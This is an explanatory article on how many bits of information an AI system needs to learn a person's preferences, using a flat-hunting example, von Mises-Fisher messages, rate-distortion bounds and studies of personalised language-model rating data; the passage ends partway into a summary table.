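# How much information is needed to specify human preferences for AI systems

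## What does it mean to measure a preference in bits?

An AI system that ranks products, books travel or moves a robot arm for someone starts with little information about what that person wants. It learns more from the person's instructions, answers and choices, and researchers in robotics, recommendation and language-model training have all had to ask how much of this input is enough. The usual unit for measuring it is the bit, which comes from information theory. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats a message as one item selected from a set of possible messages, and treats its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. For preferences, bits measure how far a system has narrowed down the possible preferences, but not how strongly the person feels about anything.

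### A preference as a list of weights

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to choose a flat for her, and she cares about price, light, noise and distance from work. The assistant scores every flat on each feature relative to the average flat on the market. Her preference is a list of four weights, one per feature. The sign of each weight shows whether she wants more or less of the feature, and its size shows how strongly. Say her weights are −0.8 for price, 0.4 for light, −0.4 for noise and −0.2 for distance. This list is a preference vector, each entry is a preference dimension, and d is the number of dimensions, here four.

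The utility of a flat is the dot product of weights and features, which is the sum of each weight times the flat's score on that feature. A flat one step more expensive than average, two steps brighter, one step quieter and at an average distance has a utility of −0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. A flat one step cheaper, average in brightness, one step noisier and one step further away has a utility of 0.8 + 0 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The assistant should choose the first flat.

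Multiplying all four weights by ten would change no ranking, so if choices are free of error, only the direction of the vector matters. Many papers therefore fix its length at 1, which is already the length of the weights above. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The match is the cosine between her true vector and the one the assistant acts on. A match of 1 is perfect, and a match of 0 is no better than chance.

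This is the standard form in the field. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses it for robots that learn how a user wants them to move, and *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) uses it for shopping assistants, with both products and preferences as unit vectors. The form assumes that the features are the right ones, since a feature nobody listed can't affect the score, and that the system can read them off each option. It also assumes that the contributions add up, which fails if light is worth nothing to her in a flat too noisy to sit in. A designer can repair that case by adding a fifth feature, "light in a quiet flat", which adds a dimension. For curved scoring functions, Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches another repair, which is to approximate the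 function with a linear one near the current best estimate. Finally, the form assumes that the weights stay constant while the system learns them, which is open to serious doubt.

### From sixteen types to four bits

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each of the four features matters either a lot or a little to the tenant. Assume the direction of each preference is already known, since hardly anyone wants to pay more for extra noise. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 preference types. Before the tenant types anything, the assistant has a probability for each type, and together these probabilities are called the prior. After she answers a question, the assistant applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's probability by the chance that a person of that type would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are called the posterior.

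If all 16 types are equally likely, singling one out takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The logarithm makes the count additive, as with Shannon's relays, where each further two-position switch doubles the number of states and adds one bit. For unequal probabilities the measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

the average number of bits needed to single out one possibility. Shannon gave the example of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, where four equally likely letters would have 2. He also proved that only a formula of this shape varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely cases and gives the same total when someone splits one choice into successive smaller ones. He put little weight on the proof himself and thought that the real justification lay in what the definition could do. Authors who use natural logarithms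 get their answers in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Now the assistant asks whether price matters a lot, and the tenant answers truthfully. The answer rules out eight of the sixteen types, so the entropy falls from 4 bits to 3. A perfect answer to a question that splits the probability evenly removes exactly one bit.

An unreliable answer removes less uncertainty than a reliable one, and the loss is larger than the error rate. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and one in a hundred is received wrongly. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the line carried only noise, half the digits would still be right by chance, but no information would get through. If the tenant's answer about price is wrong one time in ten, the same formula gives it 0.53 bits.

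### What an answer is worth on average

To score a single answer, one can measure how far it moved the assistant's probabilities. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) does this:

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior),

summed over the types. After the truthful answer on price, each surviving type has gone from 1/16 to 1/8, the ratio is 2, and the divergence is 1 bit. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them generally gives a different number.

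A worse question would be "Do all four features matter a lot to you?" A yes has a 1 in 16 chance and identifies her type, so it is worth 4 bits. A no rules out only one type and is worth log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.34 bits. The expected drop in entropy is the same. A yes leaves 0 bits of uncertainty and a no leaves log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits, so the weighted average is 3.66 bits, and 4 − 3.66 = 0.34.

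The agreement is general. Write w for the preference and q for the answer. The expected divergence is

Σ P(q) Σ P(w|q) log₂ [P(w|q) / P(w)].

The logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms. The term with log P(w|q) is minus the average entropy that remains after the answer. In the other term, averaging P(w|q) over the answers gives P(w), which leaves the entropy of the prior. The expected divergence therefore equals H(w) − average H(w|q), which is the mutual information between preference and answer, or the average information that one provides about the other. Lindley proposed in 1956 that statisticians choose experiments by this quantity, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts. Robotics researchers still use it to choose questions, most recently in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026).

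The equality holds only on average. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) describes mutual information as a property of the whole experiment, not of one realised posterior. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that price matters a lot to the tenant, but she says it does not, and her answers are right nine times in ten. The posterior is now an even split, so her answer has raised the assistant's uncertainty about price from 0.47 bits to a full bit. Yet the divergence is positive, at 0.74 bits, because the probabilities moved a lot. Averaged over both possible answers, the question is worth 0.21 bits. The same question with the same error rate was worth 0.53 bits to an assistant that started from an even split. The value of a question therefore depends on the prior as well as the wording. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity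 Sets* (2022) illustrates this with medical tests whose expected gain changes with the prior probability of the condition.

### Every finite figure needs a tolerance

The 16 types were a simplification, since real weights vary continuously. Shannon noted that specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many binary digits. A weight of 0.4 might be 0.41, or 0.4137, and every further decimal digit adds another 3.3 bits. But Shannon thought this evaded the real issue, because transmission only needs to be accurate to within a tolerance.

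With two features the trade can be worked out by hand. A preference over price and light alone is a direction in a plane. Cut the circle into four equal sectors and 2 bits name the right one; an assistant that acts on the middle of the sector is off by at most 45 degrees, a match of 0.71 at worst. With 36 sectors the cost is 5.2 bits and the worst match is 0.996. With 360 sectors it is 8.5 bits, and the match is perfect to four decimal places. So "how many bits is this preference?" has no answer until someone says how close is close enough. (The bill also grows with the number of dimensions.)

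Shannon's general treatment starts with a distance function, which assigns a penalty to every pair of true message and received message. The rate-distortion function gives the least mutual information between true and received messages that keeps the average penalty within a chosen limit. No method can meet that limit with fewer bits, and codes for long runs of messages can come arbitrarily close to this minimum.

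The number of bits doesn't measure how useful the information is, so usefulness has to be accounted for in the choice of penalty. If every flat on offer is equally far from the tenant's office, learning her distance weight to six decimal places yields many bits but changes no decision. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) makes a related point about robots that choose their questions by mutual information, arguing that lowering the entropy of the weights is the right aim only when low entropy is itself the goal.

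For continuous weights, mutual information and the KL divergence from posterior to prior have a technical advantage over entropy because they don't change with the units of measurement. If an answer narrows a weight from anywhere between 0 and 1 to the upper half of that range, the gain is one bit on any scale. Some tolerance for error is still necessary, because a finite gain leaves a posterior with some width, and the assistant's estimate of the weight remains imprecise by that amount.

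### Bits to describe, bits to supply, questions to ask

Much confusion about how much information a preference takes comes from running together three different quantities.

The description length of a preference is the number of bits needed to convey it, within a given tolerance, to a listener who initially considers every possibility equally likely. For the sixteen types, it is 4 bits.

The person usually has to supply less than the description length, because the assistant rarely starts with no information about her. If it is already 90% sure about price and undecided on the rest, the entropy of its prior is 3.47 bits, which is how much she must tell it on average. Correlations lower the figure further: if people who work from home tend to care about both light and noise, an answer about one is partly an answer about the other. Shannon's extreme example was the digits of π, which never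 end but don't need to be transmitted at all, since a machine at the receiving end can compute them. He added that an engineer may choose to ignore such knowledge and treat the digits as random, and then has to transmit every one. A preference could in principle also take many bits to write down but few to communicate to a system that can predict most of it. An assistant can also be confidently wrong, and then the person has to supply more than the description length. If it gives her true type a probability of 1/256, it needs 8 bits to reach certainty about her, twice what it would need with a uniform prior.

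The number of bits still missing sets a minimum on the number of questions needed, because a yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among K options carries at most log₂ K. Poorly chosen questions can require many more than this minimum. For example, four well-chosen yes/no questions identify one of the sixteen types, but asking "are you type 1?", "are you type 2?" and so on takes 8.4 questions on average and sometimes 15.

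Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 yields almost no information, because no user can tell the two apart and the reply is close to a coin toss. If the user could answer reliably, the reply would halve the range and provide one bit. To capture this difference, they write mutual information as the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer minus the user's own uncertainty in answering. A good question is therefore hard for the robot to predict but easy for the user to answer. An older method picks the question expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. It does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and they prove that a question with identical options is among its optimal choices. The mutual information of such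 a question is zero, the minimum.

They also account for the user's time separately from bits. They subtract a time penalty from each question's expected information, and the robot stops asking when the result is negative for even the best remaining question. Dong and colleagues instead treat the user's effort as proportional to the divergence between the assistant's prior and its posterior. That is a reasonable assumption, but a tired person answering a badly worded question may well spend a lot of effort on very few bits.

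### No more than the sources carry

The data-processing rule limits everything an assistant can learn, however clever it is. If information about a preference reaches the system through a chain of stages, and each stage receives only the output of the one before, the system can't get more information than was let through by the stage that passes on the least. In Shannon's version for telegraph lines, no way of encoding the message or decoding the signal makes more information arrive than the channel passed.

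*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the rule to human feedback. In this chain, a person's values shape her judgements, which shape the signals she gives, such as ratings or written answers. The learner sees only the signals, so its information about her values is at most the smaller of what her judgements carry about her values and what her signals carry about her judgements. Losses can also compound, leaving less information than either stage alone would pass. If the tenant misjudges one time in ten whether price matters a lot to her, her judgement carries 0.53 bits about the truth. If she then misreports that judgement one time in ten, her answer is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits.

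Cao uses the cap to derive a minimum error rate from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of picking the wrong item to the information available. With M equally likely types and I bits of information, the chance of error is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M. For sixteen types and 2 bits, that minimum is one quarter. The bound is loose, because an assistant that has perfect answers on price and light but no other information must still choose among four equally likely types, and will be wrong three times in four.

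Cao concludes that with capacity fixed, more labels alone cannot push the error below the floor. How far this applies to a single tenant depends on what the capacity covers. If her weights are stable and her mistakes are independent, ten answers together give more information about those weights than one does, and the relevant cap is the one on all ten together. Repetition does not help with what her judgements leave out. If she has never lived near a main road and doesn't know how much noise would bother her, asking her ten times will not reveal it.

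The assistant can learn from records of her past choices and data about other tenants as well as from what she says, and the cap applies to all these sources together. More computing power can help the assistant extract more of the information in them. But if they contain no information about how she feels about noise, its posterior on the weight she gives noise is the same as its prior.

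## How does the information needed grow with the number of preference dimensions?

At a fixed match, the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A preference in 1,000 dimensions takes about seventy times as many bits as one in 15, and at a match of 0.9 each further dimension adds about 1.2 bits. Both figures assume that the assistant starts with no idea which way the preference points. Dong and colleagues derive the proportionality for a shopping assistant. Counting the preferences that an assistant can tell apart gives the same result, as does Shannon's theory of approximate messages. Under other standards of accuracy, the total can grow faster than the number of dimensions, or even shrink as dimensions are added.

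### A preference, a message and some noise

In the model of Dong and colleagues, a person's preference h is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere (an ordinary globe when d is 3). The assistant starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every point equally likely before the person writes anything. Dong and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a sphere. First, if a shop drops every product that all its users would rank below some other product, each remaining product is somebody's favourite, and a sphere is a simple approximation of that set. Second, recommendation systems already tend to store products and tastes as vectors and compare them by cosine. The uniform prior is more doubtful than the sphere, because it treats a tenant as equally likely to want higher rent or lower rent.

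The person then sends a message m, which is also a unit vector, and which points only roughly in the direction of h. Its probability density is proportional to

exp(κ × h·m),

where h·m is the match between preference and message. This is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which plays the part on a sphere that the bell curve plays on a line. The number κ is the precision of the message. At κ = 0 the message has nothing to do with the preference, and as κ grows the message lands closer and closer to it.

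Because the prior is uniform, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of exactly the same form, now centred on the message m. The assistant's best single guess is therefore m. The part of the preferences that this guess misses is perpendicular to m, and every perpendicular direction is equally likely, so the assistant knows roughly how large its error is but not its direction.

### Why precision has to keep pace with d

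Write w for the match. Its density is proportional to the product of two factors:

e^(κw) × (1 − w²)^((d−3)/2).

The first factor comes from the message and favours a match near 1, while the second comes from geometry and favours a match near 0. On a globe, the circles of latitude get shorter towards the pole, so less of the surface lies near the pole than near the equator. In d dimensions, the points at match w form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − w²), whose size is proportional to a power of that radius, and the exponent grows with d. In high dimensions, almost the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, wherever one puts the pole. Two people whose preferences are independent and uniform have a match of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is 0.26 in 15 dimensions and 0.03 in 1,000, where the preferences of almost any two strangers are close to perpendicular.

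The most likely match, ρ, is where the two factors balance. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

κ = (d − 3) × ρ/(1 − ρ²).

For a given ρ, the precision κ must therefore rise in proportion to d. In 15 dimensions, a precision of 26.7 gives a most likely match of 0.8 and a mean match of 0.77. In 1,000 dimensions, the same precision gives a mean match of 0.027, hardly better than a guess, and a most likely match of 0.8 requires a precision of about 2,200. If κ grew faster than d, the match would approach 1.

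In higher dimensions, the match varies less from one message to the next, so a good average match means a good match for nearly everyone. When the most likely match is 0.8, the standard deviation is about 0.09 in 15 dimensions and 0.009 in 1,000.

### From precision to bits

The information in the message is the KL divergence from posterior to prior, averaged over preferences and messages. At any point h, the logarithm of posterior over prior is κ × h·m − log Z, where Z is the average of e^(κw) over the whole sphere. Averaging over the posterior gives

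information = κ × (mean match) − log Z.

For large d, the integral behind Z gets nearly all its value from a narrow peak around w = ρ, where the product of the two factors is greatest. The height of that peak is e^(κρ) × (1 − ρ²)^((d−3)/2), so log Z is close to κρ + ((d − 3)/2) log(1 − ρ²). The mean match is close to ρ as well. The two κρ terms cancel, and what remains is about (d/2) log(1/(1 − ρ²)). With the smaller terms accounted for, Proposition 3 of Dong and colleagues reads

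information = ((d − 2)/2) log(1/(1 − ρ²)) + error,

where the error is at most a constant times √(d/(1 − ρ²)³).

The main term grows like d and the permitted error only like √d, so the error becomes a negligible share of the total as d grows. The proposition is less useful for a particular d, because its proof doesn't aim for a sharp constant. *Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating* (2022) gives an exact formula in terms of Bessel functions. For 15 dimensions and a precision of 26.7, the formula gives 9.3 bits, compared with 9.6 from the main term. The √d bound is also looser than necessary. The proof multiplies κ, which is of order d, by the typical distance between the match and ρ, which is of order 1/√d. But the match falls on both sides of ρ and the deviations mostly cancel, so the mean is within order 1/d of ρ. At a fixed ρ, the true error therefore stays bounded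 as d grows.

This analysis is not meant for very small d. In the example of the tenant looking for a flat, which has four features (d = 4), a precision that makes 0.9 the most likely match gives a mean match of only 0.71, and the main term overstates the information by a third (2.4 bits instead of 1.8).

### Counting the preferences an assistant can tell apart

A reader who distrusts the von Mises-Fisher distribution can get the same main term without it. Suppose the assistant must reach a match of at least ρ with everybody. Whatever vector it acts on after a given message, that vector serves only the people whose preferences lie within an angle θ of it, where cos θ = ρ. Those people occupy a cap on the sphere. The cap is roughly a flat disc of radius sin θ with d − 1 dimensions, so its share of the sphere is roughly sin(θ)^(d−1). To leave nobody out, the caps must cover the sphere, and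 so the number of different messages must be at least

(1/sin θ)^(d−1).

This number grows exponentially with d, so its logarithm grows linearly. Since sin²θ = 1 − ρ², the logarithm is ((d − 1)/2) log(1/(1 − ρ²)). This is the main term of Proposition 3 with d − 1 in place of d − 2.

In 15 dimensions, a match of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, whose sine is 0.6. The rough formula gives a share of 0.6 to the power 14, or one in 1,276, and singling out one of 1,276 messages takes 10.3 bits. The exact share is smaller, about one in 10,000, which corresponds to 13.3 bits. The rough formula leaves out a factor of order √d, which matters at this size but adds only about half of log₂ d bits. In 1,000 dimensions, the same correction raises the figure from 736 bits to 742.

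The caps don't need careful arrangement either. Suppose the person and the assistant share a list of 50,000 directions drawn at random. For more than 99% of people, at least one direction on the list has a match of 0.8 or better, and sending its position takes 15.6 bits. The example shows that a single message of fixed length can come within a few bits of the minimum, although no person would search such a list.

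### No other message does better

For a uniform prior, no format can reach the same match with less information than the message in the model. That message is a mathematical convenience, but the limit also applies when people fill in forms, answer questions or write paragraphs.

The proof is short. Take any format at all. After receiving what the person sends, the assistant has some posterior Q and acts on some unit vector v. Let F be the von Mises-Fisher distribution centred on v with precision κ. Writing out the logarithms gives

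D(Q ‖ prior) = D(Q ‖ F) + κ × (mean match under Q) − log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so D(Q ‖ prior) is at least κ times the mean match, minus log Z. Averaged over everything the person might send, the left side becomes the mutual information between the preference and what she sent, and the right side becomes κ times the overall mean match, minus log Z. If κ is the precision that gives a von Mises-Fisher message the same overall mean match, the right side equals the information in that message. Any other format with the same mean match therefore carries at least as much information.

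In Shannon's terms this minimum is a rate-distortion function, and Dytso and Cardone (2024), in *Uniform Distribution on (n-1)-Sphere*, worked it out exactly for squared error. Their result converts directly. If the mean match is a, and the assistant shrinks its guess to length a to allow for its own uncertainty, the expected squared error is 1 − a². A ceiling on squared error is therefore the same thing as a floor under the mean match. In these terms Dytso and Cardone prove that the least possible information lies between

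((d − 1)/2) log(1/(1 − a²)) and (d/2) log(1/(1 − a²)).

The gap between the two bounds is half of log(1/(1 − a²)), which doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d. At a match of a = 0.9, the gap is 1.2 bits for a preference with either 15 or 1,000 dimensions.

The amount of information needed moves from the upper bound towards the lower bound as the match approaches 1. This is because a vector of known length has only d − 1 free numbers, and at fine accuracy the sphere behaves like a flat space with that many dimensions. *Lossy Compression of General Random Variables* (2021) reaches the same limit by showing that its lower bound for the sphere approaches Shannon's classical bound for a variable with d − 1 dimensions.

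The table evaluates the main term of Proposition 3, and below it the range that contains the exact minimum, in bits.

| Dimensions | Figure | Match 0.8 | Match 0.9 | Match 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Main term | 9.6 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| 15 | Exact minimum | 10.3–11.1 | 16.8–18.0 | 39.6–42.4 |
| 100 | Main term | 72 | 117 | 277 |
| 100 | Exact minimum | 73–74 | 119–120 | 280–283 |
| 1,000 | Main term | 735 | 1,196 | 2,820 |
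| 1,000 | Exact minimum | 736–737 | 1,197–1,198 | 2,823–2,826 |

The main term is slightly below the minimum because it refers to the most likely match, while the minimum refers to the mean match, which is a little lower for the same message. For 15 dimensions, the exact minima are 10.7, 17.2 and 40.1 bits. Dong and colleagues also use 15 as an example and think it may be reasonable for many product categories. They use d to mean the effective complexity of a preference, not the number of fields in a product database.

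These are small quantities of data. Even the largest figure in the table is about 350 bytes.

### Does the prior's entropy grow linearly?

Dong and colleagues explain Proposition 3 by saying that the entropy of the uniform prior grows linearly with d, so a person has to supply a proportional amount of information to reduce it noticeably. Whether this explanation is right depends on what "entropy" means for a continuous quantity.

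Differential entropy, the standard extension of Shannon's formula to continuous quantities, replaces the sum with an integral over the density. For a uniform distribution, it equals the logarithm of the size of the space. On the unit circle, this is log 2π (*Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables*, 2015), or about 2.7 bits. On the unit sphere in d dimensions, it is the logarithm of the surface area, 2π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, a smooth version of the factorial.

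This quantity rises to 5.0 bits at d = 7 and then falls, so it doesn't grow linearly. It is 2.5 bits at d = 15, negative from d = 19 onwards, and about −2,930 bits at d = 1,000. The factorial in the denominator eventually outgrows the power of π, so the surface area goes to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity faster than linearly.

The prior has negative entropy, even though it represents complete ignorance, because differential entropy compares the sphere with a patch of unit size, which is far larger than the sphere in 1,000 dimensions. A cube with sides of length 1 in 999 dimensions has a diagonal of nearly 32, while no two points on the sphere are more than 2 apart. The sign of the entropy depends on the unit of measurement, just as the logarithm of a length can change sign when one switches from metres to kilometres.

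The remark holds if entropy means the number of preferences that an assistant could distinguish at a fixed angular resolution. The area of a cap shrinks with d even faster than the area of the sphere, so the ratio of the sphere's area to the cap's grows exponentially. The logarithm of this ratio gives the linear count from the caps above. The remark is wrong for differential entropy, which a textbook reader would probably compute. Proposition 3 doesn't depend on which meaning is used, since a KL divergence doesn't depend on the unit of measurement.

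### What "a constant price" buys

Dong and colleagues sum up the linear growth by saying that the user pays a constant price for each dimension she clarifies. For large d the price is

½ log₂(1/(1 − match²)) bits per dimension,

which is 0.74 bits at a match of 0.8, 1.2 bits at 0.9, 2.8 at 0.99 and 4.5 at 0.999. It is constant in the sense that the thousandth dimension costs as much as the fifteenth, as long as the match stays the same. It isn't constant in the match.

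With these amounts of information, the assistant learns each weight only coarsely. The typical error in a weight is 44% of that weight's typical size at a match of 0.9, and still 14% at 0.99. The match can be high despite these errors because they are unrelated to one another and largely cancel in a sum over many features.

In a simple scheme, the tenant says only whether she wants more or less of each feature, and the assistant weights all features equally, using those signs. This takes one bit per dimension. For a uniformly distributed preference in many dimensions, the mean match is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The minimum needed for that match is 0.73 bits per dimension, so about a quarter of the bits she sends are unnecessary. The best possible code using one bit per dimension would reach a match of 0.87.

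*Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026), a paper on compressing long vectors for storage, proves that any code with b bits per dimension leaves an average squared error of at least (1/4)^(bd/(d−1)) for a uniform point on the sphere. The proof drops one of the d coordinates, which can only reduce the error, and then applies a rate-distortion bound to the other d − 1. In the units used here, this bound equals Dytso and Cardone's lower bound. For large d, each additional bit per dimension can cut the remaining squared error by at most a factor of four.

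An efficient message gives a rough value for every weight. Dong and colleagues compare a partial message to one in which the user specifies some of her weights exactly and leaves the rest open. This comparison conveys why the number of bits needed grows linearly with the number of features, but it is misleading if taken literally, because an exact weight takes infinitely many bits. Even if exact weights took no bits, the user would have to reveal 81% of them to reach a match of 0.9. Giving rough values for every weight is efficient when the weights are of similar size on average. If some features matter much more than others, the user should devote bits to those first.

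The information needed to improve the match also rises steeply as the match approaches perfect. In the exact solution, the information needed for a small improvement, in nats per unit of match, equals the precision κ of the best message. In 15 dimensions, raising the match by 0.01 takes about 0.5 bits at 0.8 and about 1 bit at 0.9. At 0.99, 1 bit raises it by only about 0.001. Close to a perfect match, halving the remaining shortfall in d dimensions takes about (d − 1)/2 bits, which is 7 bits in 15 dimensions and 500 in 1,000. *von Mises-Fisher distributions and their statistical divergence* (2022) describes the same slow growth in terms of precision. The information gained over a uniform prior rises only with the logarithm of κ, but the multiplier on that logarithm grows with d.

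### When the error must stay below a fixed amount

A fixed match is a relative standard because it limits the error as a share of the whole preference. An absolute standard can change how the total information needed varies with d, depending on whether the weights get smaller as features are added.

On the unit sphere, the squares of the weights add up to 1, so a typical weight shrinks as dimensions are added, with a size of 1/√d in d dimensions. Suppose the assistant must estimate each weight with a typical error of at most 0.1. In 15 dimensions, where the typical weight is 0.26, this takes about 20 bits. The number of bits needed peaks at about 26 near d = 37. In 100 dimensions the typical weight is itself 0.1, so an assistant with no information about what the person wants can meet the standard by assuming every weight is zero. A fixed error per weight is therefore a poor standard for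 vectors of fixed length.

Alternatively, the weights can be left in natural units, such as pounds of monthly rent, so that each weight is the amount one step of light or quiet is worth to the tenant. Suppose that weights vary between people along a bell curve with a standard deviation of £50, and that the assistant must know each to within £5. This takes log₂(50/5), or 3.3 bits per dimension, which comes to about 50 bits for 15 features and 3,320 bits for 1,000. Growth is linear again, because reducing every error tenfold is equivalent to requiring a fixed match of about 0.995.

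But the errors in the individual weights add up when the assistant values a flat. If a flat differs from the average by one step on each of d features, some up and some down, the typical error in its estimated worth is £5 × √d, which is £19 for 15 features and £158 for 1,000. The assistant's ranking may not suffer, because the differences in worth between flats grow by the same factor. The larger error still matters to a tenant deciding whether a flat is worth its asking rent.

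To keep the error in the total at £19 with 1,000 features, the assistant must know each weight to within about 61 pence. That takes 6.4 bits per dimension and about 6,350 bits altogether, nearly twice as many as before. If σ² is the variance of a single weight and D is the permitted squared error in the total, the formula is

(d/2) log₂(dσ²/D).

Because d appears inside the logarithm, the number of bits needed per dimension rises by one each time the number of dimensions quadruples. The formula is the classical one for normally distributed weights, but Dytso and Cardone show that for weights on a sphere whose radius grows like √d, the ratio of the bits needed to the formula's value approaches 1 as d increases. The change from d to d log d growth therefore comes from the accuracy standard, not the shape of the prior.

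## How many dimensions do human preferences have?

Nobody has counted the dimensions of human preferences, but an assistant has to learn only those on which people differ enough to affect its choices, given the accuracy it needs. Their number, the effective dimension, can be far smaller than the number of features in a product database. In studies of how people rate AI answers, a few components (about six in one case) give most of the available improvement. But these studies collected few answers per person on narrow tasks, so they are better evidence about which dimensions to learn first than about how many exist. When the value of one thing depends on what comes with it, the number of dimensions can grow exponentially with the number of things.

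### Weights too small to be worth a bit

The number of bits grows in proportion to d when all the weights have the same typical size. Suppose instead that each weight varies between people along its own bell curve, independently of the others, and write σᵢ² for the variance of weight i. Before the tenant says anything, the assistant can guess the average weight among tenants, and its expected squared error is then σᵢ². Reducing that error to Dᵢ takes at least

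½ log₂(σᵢ²/Dᵢ) bits.

The assistant can tolerate a certain total error across all the weights. The problem is to divide this total among them so that the tenant supplies as few bits as possible.

A fraction of a bit removes more error from a weight whose error is still large. If two weights have both received bits and one has the larger remaining error, shifting a little information towards it lowers the total error at no cost. The best division therefore leaves the same error, θ, in every weight that receives any bits. A weight with a variance below θ has a smaller error than that before the tenant has spoken, so it gets no bits. The total is

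Σ ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ), summed over the weights with σᵢ² > θ.

Information theorists call this rule reverse water-filling because θ acts like a water level. The part of each variance below θ stays unknown, and the effective dimension is the number of variances that exceed θ.

If the variances between tenants are 16 for price, 4 for light, 0.8 for noise and 0.2 for distance, then setting θ to 1 gives price 2 bits, light 1 bit and the other two features none. These 3 bits cut the squared error to 14% of its starting value. Spreading them evenly over the four features would cut it only to 35%.

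The effect is much larger with many dimensions. For 1,000 weights of equal variance, cutting the squared error to 10% (a match of about 0.95) takes 1.66 bits per weight, or 1,661 bits. If the variances instead fall off as 1/i², the second weight has a quarter of the variance of the first and the tenth has a hundredth. The variances then add up to 1.644, so the total error can be 0.164. The water level that gives this error is 0.0071, and only the first 11 variances exceed it. Reaching the same 10% error therefore takes 14 bits in total, and the assistant learns nothing about the other 989 weights.

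The proportional saving from unequal weights shrinks as the accuracy requirement gets stricter. Cutting the error to 1% takes 3,322 bits for the equal weights, twice as many as before. For the unequal weights it takes 160 bits, more than eleven times as many as before, because 114 dimensions now need bits.

A weight matters only if the options differ on that feature, so the relevant variance is the weight's variance times the feature's variance. When weights are correlated, as they often are, the assistant can replace them with uncorrelated combinations, called principal components, and apply the same rule to those. The bell curves are a cautious assumption, since no other distribution with the same variances and correlations needs more bits.

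### Unequal features in the shopping model

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues divide the features into two groups, and the user sends a separate message about each. The first group accounts for a share μ² of the utility and the second for the rest. The problem then splits into two independent copies of the original, each with the effort required divided by that group's share of the utility. If the first group accounts for 80% of the utility, describing it in effect takes a quarter as much effort as describing the second.

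Their formulas reduce to reverse water-filling when the assistant makes a single recommendation, both groups are large and each nat of communication carries a penalty of λ in either group. The best messages then leave an error of λ/2 per dimension in each group, except that the user sends nothing about a group whose share of the utility per dimension is below λ/2. For example, suppose that 10 of 100 features carry 80% of the utility and that λ/2 is 0.008. The user sends about 17 bits about those 10 features and none about the other 90, which leaves a squared error of 28%. If all 100 features had equal weight, reaching the same error would take 92 bits.

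In the appendix, the two groups of features can also differ in how hard they are to put into words. A user who can easily state her budget but not her taste in style does best to describe the budget and let the assistant show her a range of styles. The message can therefore contain no bits about a feature that matters a great deal, but the number of options the assistant must show instead grows exponentially with the number of features left undescribed.

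### Few components in ratings of AI answers

Most of the evidence on how unequal real preferences are comes from attempts to personalise language models. Researchers collect many people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to learn a small set of shared scoring rules. They then model a new person's preferences as a weighted sum of these rules, so the system has to learn only that person's weights. If this works with few rules and few choices from the new person, the effective dimension is low.

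*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each person as a blend of K prototypes. With K = 2 and 10 answers from each new person, the method correctly predicted 91.6% of that person's other choices between summaries of Reddit posts. But the labels in this version of the data depend only on length, with a majority preferring the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. Because the data have one dimension by construction, the test shows that the method can find a dimension, but can't show how many dimensions people's preferences have.

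*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets. The first consists of simulated users whose tastes are random mixtures of ten existing scoring models. The second uses the Reddit summaries again, but with the real choices of 40 paid annotators. The third is PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. New users in PRISM supplied only about four comparisons each.

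Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, come closest to counting dimensions. They varied the number of shared rules on PRISM, with 40 answers per user, and found little improvement beyond six. The singular values of the data, which measure how much each successive component contributes, also levelled off at about six. However, the method needs participants to rate the same pairs of answers, and hardly any two PRISM participants did. The researchers therefore used a language model to simulate the participants, so six may partly reflect how many ways the language model distinguishes between people.

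In a small test with 28 volunteers, the shared rules came from simulated users with seven traits. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In simulations, training a separate model for each user took 25 times as many answers from that user as fitting the weights.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 550,000 comparisons, each between a preferred and a rejected answer. They used a language model to represent each answer as a list of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. They then subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's and computed the principal components of the differences. Most of the components that predicted preferences well were among the first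 40, and using more than 100 brought no further gain.

| Study | Preferences tested | Answers per new user | Personalised accuracy | Accuracy of one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
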